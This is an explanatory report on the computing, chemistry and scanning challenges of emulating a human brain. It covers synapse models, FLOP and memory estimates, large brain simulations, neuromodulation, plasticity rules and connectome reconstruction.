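The synapse model that needs the least computation is a single fixed number, called the weight. When a spike arrives, the program immediately adds the weight to the receiving neuron's input. At a real synapse, the current rises and then fades over some milliseconds, so many models instead use a curve that does the same, such as the alpha function. The curve can describe either the current or the conductance. Using conductance takes more computation, but it lets the effect of a spike depend on the receiving cell's voltage, as it does in the brain. More detailed models simulate how receptors open, close and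 stop responding. The most detailed simulate how the transmitter diffuses across the gap, and researchers mostly use them to study one synapse at a time.

A synapse's strength also depends on how active it has been in the last second or so, which a fixed weight cannot capture. The Tsodyks-Markram model accounts for this by giving each synapse a limited stock of transmitter. A fraction x of the stock is ready for use, and a spike releases a fraction u of what is ready, so the spike's effect is proportional to u times x. If u is one half and the stock starts full, three spikes in quick succession have effects of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the stock then refills over hundreds of milliseconds. At other synapses, each spike briefly raises u, so the second spike has more effect than the first. These changes fade within seconds, so a brain model with no other kind of plasticity could not form memories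 that last until the next day.

### The arithmetic for one human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two scenarios for running a whole brain in real time. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses. The other, which they call moderately complex, uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. Neither includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term plasticity.

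In the second scenario, simulating the neurons takes the 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s shown in the table. Updating a synapse takes about eight operations per step, and there are 10,000 steps per second, so each synapse requires about 80,000 operations per second. For about 170 trillion synapses, that comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 98% of the total.

Nearly all of this work is wasted. A typical neuron fires perhaps once a second, so in most steps a synapse's variables only drift back towards rest. The drift follows a known exponential formula, so a program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike arrives, calculate the variables' current values from the elapsed time, and then apply the spike. This method is called event-driven simulation. Each update takes about 100 operations, mostly to calculate the exponentials, but at one spike a second the synapses need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, some 800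 times less than before.

The saving for the whole simulation is much smaller. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, and no simple formula can skip ahead to their later state, so they still need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The total therefore falls only about 44-fold, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the requirement drops by several orders of magnitude even in this scenario, but by these counts that is true only of the synapses. The saving also shrinks if neurons fire more often. At ten spikes a second, the synapses would need 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, over half as much as the neurons.

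Event-driven synapses reduce computation more in the simpler scenario, because its neurons require so little. If every synapse of one type has the same alpha function, a point neuron can keep a single running sum for all of them, and each arriving spike takes only an addition or two. The whole brain would then need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More detail raises the figure just as quickly. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

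In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom put the requirement between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Coarse models of groups of neurons would need 10¹⁵, while tracking protein complexes throughout every cell would need 10³⁰. The 2025 estimates fall in the lower third of that range on a logarithmic scale, but only because Zanichelli and colleagues chose to make them for simple models. No experiment since 2008 has ruled out the need for more detail. El Capitan, an American supercomputer capable of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, could in theory run the version that needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at about one-eighth of real-time speed. Reaching 10³⁰ FLOP/s would take more than 500 billion El Capitans.

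A much-quoted lower number comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Such software can use whatever method takes the least computation, and it need not contain anything that corresponds to a neuron. An emulation has to follow the brain's own method, even where that method is inefficient. An emulation of a person multiplying two large numbers on paper has to calculate trillions of synaptic events over several minutes, while an ordinary processor gets the product in a few operations. An emulation could therefore need ten thousand times as much computing power as Carlsmith's figure, even if that figure is exactly right.

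### Memory and the links between chips

Counting operations makes brain simulation look easier than it is, because processors also have to wait for data from memory and other chips. Over the past two decades, peak computing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the rate at which chips can read their memory and 1.4-fold for the capacity of the links between chips. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Memory size has also grown more slowly than computing speed. The supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but it has only 540 times as much memory.

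Suppose that each synapse needs 16 bytes, which is room for four numbers: its weight, its target and the two Tsodyks-Markram variables. All 170 trillion synapses then take up 2.7 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, holds 80 gigabytes and reads about 3 terabytes a second. The number of H100s a brain needs depends on which of these limits is used:

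| | Every synapse updated every step | Synapses updated only on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the arithmetic | About 210,000 | About 5,000 |
| Chips needed to hold the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Chips needed to read the synapses in time | About 9 million | Far fewer, but the reads are scattered and inefficient |

With constant updating, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Event-driven updating removes most of the data transfer, but the state of every synapse must still be stored between spikes, so the amount of memory needed determines the size of the machine. Long-term plasticity would increase that amount, since each synapse would have to store more about its past.

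Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a human brain in their moderately complex scenario would need a very large cluster, but no more computing power than Colossus, which the company xAI built from 100,000 H100s. This comparison makes emulation look easier than it is, because the peak speed quoted for Colossus, more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, relies on circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. Those circuits suit AI training, but a brain's synapses are sparse and irregular, so a simulation of them can make little use of the circuits. Without them, 100,000 H100s perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ 32-bit operations a second, half of what the scenario needs when every synapse is updated every step. Zanichelli and colleagues do warn that real speeds can fall well short of theoretical peaks.

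The links between machines cause a different problem, because each spike is a tiny message that must reach thousands of neurons, many of them on other machines. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a human-sized model run on LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was 357 bytes, and each process had to send messages to about 19,000 others. Network links work best with packets of several kilobytes, so messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity.

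The solution relies on nerve fibres being slow. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so most messages are not urgent. The program groups messages that are going the same way and forwards them together from machine to machine while the processors are busy with other calculations. This made the whole application 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication software. Even so, the run sustained 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 1% of the processors' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

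Without this kind of engineering, adding computers can achieve little. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) enlarged a random network and its cluster together, from 3 computers to 30. Each computer had the same share of the work as before, yet the simulation took almost three times as long. The largest network had 860 million neurons, 1% of the human number, and needed 667 seconds to simulate a tenth of a second. Feng and colleagues did much better, keeping 91% of their efficiency as they scaled up. But they too reached a limit when they tried to speed up a model of fixed size. When they went from 9,216 to 18,432 computers with a model of half a brain, communication took too long to fit within the time spent on calculations, and efficiency fell to 71%. This matters for running an emulation in real time or faster, because at some point extra computers stop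 helping.

Neuromorphic chips place memory beside the circuits that compute, and they do work only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 held a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system, from 2024, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would have enough neurons for a human brain, but providing enough synapses would take over 1,300. These chips suit simple spiking models better than Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and their advantage shrinks in dense networks that fire a lot, because the chip has to handle many more events.

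### Brain-sized runs

The ambition to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer is about two decades old. Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and ten years later it published a detailed compartment model of a tiny piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. Markram then led the campaign for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* described its goal as a complete simulation of the human brain. Many neuroscientists publicly objected to the plan within a year of its start, and the project never came close to that goal.

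Futurism writes that the project largely failed. That is a fair judgment of its original promise, but the project also helped pay for software that people still use. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, the neurophysicist Markus Diesmann credits the project with part of the development of NEST, which simulates networks of point neurons and is now part of a standard test for processors.

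Other groups have since run models as large as a human brain, or nearly so.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower than real time |
| Digital Twin Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | About 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | About 32 times slower |
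| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Main phase took about 2,900 seconds |

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons but comparatively few of its synapses. Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Japan tested its model of the cerebellum on a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's output neurons, fired at between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range of 20 to 100 measured in animals. This is a sensible check, though the range is wide enough that many wrong models would pass it.

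The Digital Twin Brain, the Fudan University model whose wiring came from MRI scans, ran at a speed that depended on how often its neurons fired. Average firing rates ranged from 7 to 30 spikes a second. The researchers first tuned a smaller version with 200 million neurons, then adjusted the full model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. The correlation between the model's activity and the scans reached 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ratings. However, a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different networks could match the scans equally well.

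The mouse run is much smaller but models each cell in far more detail. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex that has 86 connected regions and includes the branches of its neurons. Yamazaki's group built it with the Allen Institute in Seattle, which supplied data on cell types and connections. The 32-fold slowdown comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), so it is less certain than the others. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that a successful run "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks simulations this detailed are now technically possible even for a monkey's brain.

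Diesmann's team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany is preparing a comparable run on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. It would simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cerebral cortex. The plan is based on work by Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs. To see whether a bigger one would fit in memory, they had four GPUs each build their share of it as though thousands of others were present, and measured the memory used. This method gives a good estimate of memory use but cannot show how fast the full network would run. In the same work, a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time.

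### Why none of these runs is an emulation

Thomas Nowotny, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, said of the Jülich plan in the New Scientist article *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer* that simulating something the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain. As with the Fudan model, the problem is the wiring. In the cerebellum model, the chance that two neurons connect depends on the distance between them, following a bell curve. CerebroSim uses an MRI scan to divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks and estimate how strongly each block connects to every other. That gives at most 400 million numbers, from which the program has to produce 100 trillion synapses, or at least 250,000 per number. It generates the synapses, their weights and their delays at random. The model therefore lacks whatever the scanned person had learned, and it cannot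 learn anything new because Feng and colleagues left out plasticity for lack of reliable data.

The mouse model draws on much better data, but from many different mice. It describes a typical mouse cortex, and no particular animal's.

These runs are still useful evidence of the computing power needed, because a random network with realistic numbers of neurons, synapses and spikes takes about as much arithmetic to simulate as a real brain at the same level of detail. Real wiring might reduce communication between chips, since most of a neuron's connections are to near neighbours, which a program could keep on the same chip.

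Some of the best techniques for saving memory, however, work only if the wiring is random. Feng and colleagues can avoid storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program feeds the neuron's number and a few other values into a random number generator, which produces the same list of synapses every time. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Golosio and colleagues store each synapse but use a similar method to save time. The sending and receiving GPUs start their random number generators from the same seed, so both work out the same connections without exchanging messages.

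An emulation could use neither method. No seed can generate an actual person's synapses, so the computer would have to store all of them and change them as the emulation learned. Even loading a measured connectome from a file, instead of generating a new network for each run, is future work for Golosio and colleagues.

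## Brain chemistry and learning

The largest brain simulations to date treat neurons as electrical devices that affect each other only through synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues find that most brain models leave out neuromodulation, and that nobody knows how much this and several other omissions matter. Even *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), which models one of the smallest nervous systems known, leaves out signals that travel outside synapses.

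Some of the missing parts, such as gap junctions, would be easy to add. These pores join two neurons directly, so current flows between the cells in proportion to their voltage difference, as it does between two compartments of one cell. Neuromodulators, including the neuropeptides, are harder to model because a neuron can release them away from any synapse, and they diffuse to any nearby cell with the right receptor. Hormones travel further, through the blood, so a model that includes them must also include some of the body. Glia absorb potassium and used neurotransmitter, which affects how easily neurons fire and how long signals last. The molecular processes behind learning change neurons and synapses over minutes to weeks.

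### From acetylcholine to a more excitable neuron

Acetylcholine acts as a fast transmitter at some synapses and as a slow modulator elsewhere. One of its slow effects works through a potassium channel called KCNQ2/3, which is partly open in a resting neuron. Potassium leaks out through the channel, keeping the neuron's voltage low. The channel works only while it is bound to a membrane lipid called PIP₂.

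Jensen, Falkenburger and colleagues (2022), in *Biophysical physiology of phosphoinositide rapid dynamics and regulation in living cells*, timed each step by attaching fluorescent tags to the molecules involved. They used a drug that imitates acetylcholine:

1. The drug binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, which changes shape in well under 100 milliseconds.
2. The receptor activates a relay molecule inside the cell, called a G protein, in about 130 milliseconds.
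3. The G protein reaches an enzyme, phospholipase C, and switches it on. This contact takes about 650 milliseconds.
4. The enzyme breaks down PIP₂, and half of it is gone within 4 to 7 seconds.
5. The channels lose their PIP₂ and close, about 5 seconds after the enzyme switches on.

With less potassium leaking out, the neuron is closer to its threshold, so an input that was too weak before may now make it spike. Once the drug is gone, the cell rebuilds its PIP₂ and the channels recover over a minute or two. Most of these timings come from a human kidney cell line, but the current fell about as quickly in rat neurons.

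Kruse and Whitten (2021), in *Control of Neuronal Excitability by Cell Surface Receptor Density and Phosphoinositide Metabolism*, joined this pathway to a spiking model of a rat sympathetic neuron, a type that lies outside the brain and helps control the organs. Besides the voltage and the channel gates, their model needs state variables for the active receptors, G protein and enzyme, for PIP₂ and the lipid that the cell makes it from, for calcium, and for the channels that hold PIP₂. The last of these follows a simple equation:

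dB/dt = k · (P · F − K · B)

B is the number of channels holding PIP₂, F is the number without it, and P is the amount of PIP₂ in the membrane. K measures how loosely PIP₂ binds, and k sets the speed. When the enzyme lowers P, channels lose PIP₂ faster than they gain it, so B falls and the potassium current shrinks.

Kruse and Whitten gave the model a simulated dose of the drug for 20 seconds. With 12.5 receptors per square micrometre of membrane, the model neuron stayed silent, and with 15 it fired a train of spikes. Real neurons of this type have about 16. Closing the KCNQ channels raised the voltage by only about 2 millivolts, which was not enough to make the neuron fire. It fired only if the drug also reduced the flow of calcium into the cell and so closed a second kind of potassium channel.

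Even this well-studied pathway is in dispute. *Involvement of Ca2+ in Signaling Mechanisms Mediating Muscarinic Inhibition of M Currents* (2022) argues that loss of PIP₂ is not the main reason the KCNQ current falls in these neurons. A model could therefore match the recordings using the wrong mechanism, then mispredict how the same cell responds to a different drug or transmitter.

### The same wiring under different chemistry

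The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that controls the stomach. It produces a filtering rhythm of about one cycle a second and a chewing rhythm about ten times slower. *Women in Neuroscience* recounts that Eve Marder found the circuit's activity changes in direct response to neuromodulators. When she began to study it, neuroscientists commonly assumed that a circuit's connections determined its output.

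Researchers can keep the ganglion alive in a dish, add a modulator and record the nerves that lead to the stomach muscles. Dopamine alters several of the neurons' membrane currents, the strength of their synapses and the place on the nerve fibre where spikes start, according to the review *Dopamine*. Some modulators also change which circuit a neuron belongs to. Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024), in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, studied a crab neuron that normally takes part only in the filtering rhythm but joins both rhythms at once when exposed to one neuropeptide.

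The effect of a modulator also depends on the other chemicals present. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, examined how the hormones of different feeding states affect the chewing circuit. In plain salt solution, the neuropeptide they tested started the chewing rhythm only occasionally. The same modulator can also affect individual animals differently, as *Does Differential Receptor Distribution Underlie Variable Responses to a Neuropeptide* notes, so a modeller cannot assume that an effect measured in one crab holds for all crabs.

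The worm *C. elegans* allows a broader test, because biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons in the heads of 113 worms and recorded the other neurons' calcium levels, which rise with activity. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a reliable response by a strict statistical test.

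Randi and colleagues compared these responses with the predictions of a model based on the wiring map. Pairs of neurons with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But over all pairs, the model's R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, which means that assuming the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. They then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every mapped connection, and the fit improved but remained poor.

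To find out whether chemistry explained the mismatch, they tested 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other modulators. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the wiring model predicted that three particular types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. Another 53 pairs of neurons responded in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate only through diffusing chemicals. Some of the chemical signals took effect in less than a second.

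The wiring map alone therefore predicts activity badly, but neuropeptides explain only part of the failure. The model fitted the mutants better than it fitted normal worms, but still poorly. Unknown synapse strengths and mistaken assumptions in the model probably account for much of the rest. The worms were also unusual, because researchers had immobilised them and the genes added for the experiment made this strain move at a fifth of the normal speed or less.

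*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps the routes that neuropeptide signals could take. The researchers began with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept 92 that worked at low concentrations. They then looked up which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor, and counted two such neurons as connected if their fibres ran in the same bundle.

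By this count, peptides could link 34% of all pairs of neurons in the worm, whereas synapses link 2.5%. Only about 5% of the pairs that peptides could link also have a chemical synapse. But these possible links are inferred mostly from gene activity. A neuron may make a peptide and rarely release it, or too little may reach the receptor to have any effect. Researchers would have to test which of the map's roughly 31,000 possible links matter.

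Peptides may be less important for fast signalling in larger brains. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides spread by diffusion, which suits a tiny animal, and that a mammal's size might limit how fast and how far they act. But mammals have the same kind of system. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most or all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them. American regulators have approved 50 drugs that act on peptide receptors, including treatments for insomnia, so these signals affect human behaviour.

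### Plasticity from milliseconds to weeks

Most of these chemical effects wear off. A memory needs a change that lasts, and the brain changes on several timescales at once.

| Timescale | What changes | How models represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and channel gates | Equations for the neuron |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Transmitter ready for release | Tsodyks-Markram synapses |
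| Minutes to hours | Strength of existing synapses | Spike-timing and calcium rules |
| Hours to days | Proteins that make new strengths last | Partial models of a few pathways |
| Days to weeks | Which synapses exist | Simple rules for growth and pruning |

The best-known rule for changing a synapse's strength is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. The strength w then changes by

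Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move further apart. Suppose both time constants are 20 milliseconds, A₊ is 1% of the synapse's maximum strength and A₋ is 1.2%. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, it may have helped cause the second spike, and the synapse strengthens by 0.61% of its maximum. If it fires 10 milliseconds after, the synapse weakens by 0.73% of its maximum. With 60 milliseconds between the spikes, the synapse barely changes.

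This rule takes no account of whether the result was good for the animal. Modellers often add a temporary tag e to each synapse, which the spike-timing rule sets and which fades within about a second. The strength then changes only if a modulator M, such as dopamine, is present while the tag lasts:

dw/dt = η · M(t) · e(t)

Here η sets the speed of learning. If a reward releases dopamine half a second after the spikes, the synapse strengthens. If no reward comes, the tag the spikes left at the synapse fades and its strength stays the same. An error in modeling dopamine would therefore affect what an emulation learned, as well as its mood and alertness.

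Researchers worked out these rules mostly by imposing neat patterns of spikes on neurons in the laboratory, and the rules may not hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. The rules also leave out how a memory becomes permanent. In *What is memory?* (2016), the cell biologist Kelsey Martin describes experiments on rodents and goldfish showing that long-term memory requires making new proteins and short-term memory does not. The spike-timing rule omits how activity triggers the production of these proteins and how they reach the right synapses, and a full model would need both.

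### A brain with fixed synapses

A model without long-term plasticity could still act. Its synapses would already store what the original brain had learned, so it might recognise a friend or hold a short conversation. It could also keep a phone number in mind for a few seconds, because connected neurons can keep one another active.

But nothing that happened to it would leave a lasting trace. Suppose an emulated woman hears a visitor's name in the morning. Her neurons respond, some synapses briefly run short of transmitter, and a modulator may stay raised for a few minutes. By the afternoon all of these have returned to their usual levels and every synapse is as strong as it was before the visit, so she cannot recall the name. A language model with fixed weights can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation because the software keeps the text available to it, but a brain has no such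 transcript and has to change itself to remember.

To add plasticity, modellers need to know how synapses change. The imaging that maps synapses cannot show this because it works only on dead tissue and so captures each synapse at a single moment, while a learning rule relates a synapse's strength before some activity to its strength afterwards.

Researchers partly get around this by comparing animals. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice that had learned to fear a place had fewer of one complex kind of contact in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In these contacts, a single sending terminal meets several receiving points. The same researchers' earlier work had suggested that young and old mice store this kind of memory through different changes to their synapses. Such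 comparisons can reveal an average effect of learning, but they cannot show how one synapse changed or which spikes and chemicals caused the change. Light microscopes can follow individual synapses in a living brain for long periods, but they show little of the chemistry inside.

### Where the brain keeps memories

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mainly by changing its synapses. A minority think at least part of a memory is stored in molecules inside the neurons. If the minority is right, a perfect map of a person's synapses could miss much of what that person knows.

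Gallistel (2021) argues in *The physical basis of memory* that memories are stored in molecules, based on what memories contain. A desert ant can search for food for over an hour, wander more than a kilometre and then head straight home. It does this by keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. It also stores the location of any food it finds, so it can return later. The ant therefore remembers quantities in a form it can use in calculations. In Gallistel's view, a strengthened synapse records only that two things are associated, not how they are related. Gallistel concludes that brains must write facts into molecules using some code, as cells do with genes.

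Some biological evidence also suggests that memories may be stored inside cells. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) cites findings that most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days, while memories can last for decades. It acknowledges that a structure can outlast its individual molecules if the cell keeps replacing them. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained sea slugs to withdraw more strongly when touched, then injected their RNA into untrained slugs, which also showed the stronger reflex. However, a heightened reflex is much simpler than a memory of a fact, and the experiment did not show that the slugs stored it in RNA. Careful attempts to replicate older reports of memory transfer in flatworms and rodents had failed.

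Defenders of synaptic storage accept that molecules matter. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) replies to Gallistel that learning changes many molecules inside a neuron, but that these changes take effect at its synapses. Researchers studying engrams, the physical traces of memories, tag the neurons that are active while a mouse learns to fear a place, and later switch those neurons on with light. The mouse freezes, even somewhere safe. This shows that activity in a particular group of cells can bring back a fear, but it doesn't show whether the trace lies inside those cells or in the connections between them.

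Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, find problems both with the view that memories are stored in synapses and with the view that they are stored in molecules inside neurons. Experimenters have brought back fear memories after erasing the synaptic strengthening that came with learning, which is hard to explain if that strengthening was the memory. But nobody has demonstrated a mechanism by which molecules inside a neuron could store a memory and make it available for recall.

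Connections seem able to store facts, contrary to Gallistel's strongest claim. Large language models recall dates, distances and definitions, which they can store only in numerical weights, most of which work as connection strengths. This does not show that brains do the same, and language models usually need far more repetition than an ant that remembers a food source after one visit. Anyone who wants to copy a particular person would be wise to preserve the molecules inside neurons as well as the synapses.

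### How exact the chemistry must be

People can tolerate considerable disturbance to their brain chemistry. Antidepressants change emotional responses, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) interfere with forming new memories, and a night without sleep makes it harder to retain the previous day's learning. Some studies link a common variant of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to small differences in thinking. Yet people affected in these ways can generally still hold a conversation, plan a meal and recognise their friends. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be coherent but changed, like someone on permanent medication.

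But this evidence is biased towards mild disturbances. Doctors avoid drugs that leave patients incoherent, and gene variants that badly harm their carriers rarely become common. Jensen and colleagues note that mutations in the enzymes that make and recycle lipids such as PIP₂ can cause severe malformations or kill an embryo. A medicated brain also has only a few things wrong with it, and its other systems can partly compensate. An emulation might have thousands of wrong settings at once, including some in the systems that would otherwise compensate.

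Sensitivity can also vary sharply within a single pathway. In Kruse and Whitten's model, raising the number of receptors above the normal 16 per square micrometre barely increased the loss of PIP₂, but lowering it from 15 to 12.5 silenced the neuron. Whole circuits may be less sensitive. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) found that moderate concentrations of several modulators together made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. Real brains always contain many modulators, so an error in one may do less harm than experiments with a single chemical suggest.

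Learning rules probably need the greatest accuracy, because their errors can accumulate. Suppose a model strengthens a synapse by an extra hundred-thousandth of its maximum strength at every spike. That is about a six-hundredth of the change in the spike-timing example, too small to notice in a short test. At one spike a second, the error would reach 86% of the synapse's maximum strength after a day. Real neurons regulate themselves in ways that counteract this kind of drift, and a model would need to do the same.

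### More unknowns than arithmetic

Brain chemistry need not make an emulation much harder to run, because most of it changes slowly. If a model tracks 20 chemical variables per neuron and updates each one 100 times a second, with 10 operations per update, 86 billion neurons require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is less than 1% of the computation needed to simulate the neurons' electrical activity with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each.

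Simulating the chemistry in every synapse would take more computation. A single calcium variable per synapse, updated at the same rate, would need 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, over half as much as those neurons. If each synapse also needed another 16 bytes to track its learning, the memory required would double to 5.4 petabytes, which would fill about 68,000 H100 chips. These increases are manageable, and the computation would become impractical only if a model had to follow individual molecules or protein complexes throughout the brain.

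Finding out what to put in the equations is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulatory signals in the brain. The learning rules would need separate experiments. A 2026 memo on brain emulation and AI safety describes a hypothetical experiment in which researchers would grow human neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a chosen way, fix them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules under a microscope. The last steps destroy the cells, so each measurement shows the result at only one moment.

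The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. An AI model, Claude, wrote most of the appendix that contains these figures, so they are only a rough guide. The memo also estimates that replacing the experiments with detailed molecular simulations would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. This assumes that programmers first adapt the software to run on GPUs, which nobody has yet done. With current methods, the simulations would cost 10 to 100 times as much.

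Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. With 1,000 types of neuron, ten chemical conditions, ten patterns of activity and ten moments in time, measuring every combination once would take a million measurements. If the rule at a synapse depends on the types of both the sending and the receiving neuron, the number rises to a billion. Neurons in a dish are also young and lack their normal surroundings, so some of the rules found there might not apply to an adult brain. But most of this work would probably need to be done only once, because people are likely to differ much more in their wiring than in the rules by which their synapses change.

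## Scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working model

Because brain wiring differs from person to person, copying someone requires a scan of that person's own brain. The largest piece of human brain scanned in enough detail to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It came from the cortex of a woman who had surgery for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues released the images in 2021 as a dataset called H01 and published a journal paper on it in 2024.

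### From tissue to wiring diagram

Brain tissue starts to decay as soon as its blood supply stops, so technicians first soak it in chemicals that lock its proteins in place, a step called fixation. They then stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes look dark under an electron microscope, and set it in hard resin.

Next, a diamond knife cuts the block into sections. The H01 sample was 170 micrometres thick, which makes some 5,000 sections of about 33 nanometres each. The sections have to be this thin because the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the finest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signal away) are about 50 nanometres across. Specialists usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

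The microscope photographs every section, and software aligns and stacks the images. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best alignment programs misplace as few as 0.06% of neighbouring images, or about three in a stack of 5,000. The H01 images take up 1.4 petabytes. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of a fruit fly's brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

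A neural network then works out which voxels belong to the same cell, and another program finds the synapses. Most of the problems start at this stage because small errors add up along an axon. With voxels 20 nanometres deep, one millimetre of axon runs through 50,000 images. If the software follows the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.999% of the time, it has a 61% chance of tracing the whole millimetre without a mistake. Over a centimetre, the chance is below 1%. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

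The mistakes are either split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, or merge errors, which join two separate neurons. People correct both by proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a common workflow in which software lists pairs of fragments that might belong together, and a proofreader accepts or rejects each pair. Finding where a stray fragment belongs takes longer, because the proofreader must consider many possible places. Nobody can check every voxel, so projects aim for a certain level of completeness and accept that some errors will remain.

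### What the cubic-millimetre datasets contain

The MICrONS project produced a mouse counterpart to H01. It recorded the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then scanned the same tissue, so researchers can compare what a neuron did with how it was connected.

| | MICrONS | H01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Mouse visual cortex | Human temporal cortex |
| Volume | 1 cubic millimetre | About 1.05 cubic millimetres |
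| Neurons | About 100,000 | About 16,000 |
| Neurons fully proofread | About 1,700 by 2025 | 104 at first release |
| Activity recorded beforehand | Yes | No |

*SynAnno* (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, 2025) reports that H01, a scan of human brain tissue, contains 150 million synapses and more than 57,000 cells, most of which are not neurons. Experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the reconstruction of each of the first 104 neurons. At that rate, one person working full-time would need 28 years to correct all 16,000 neurons in H01 and 150 million years to correct a whole human brain.

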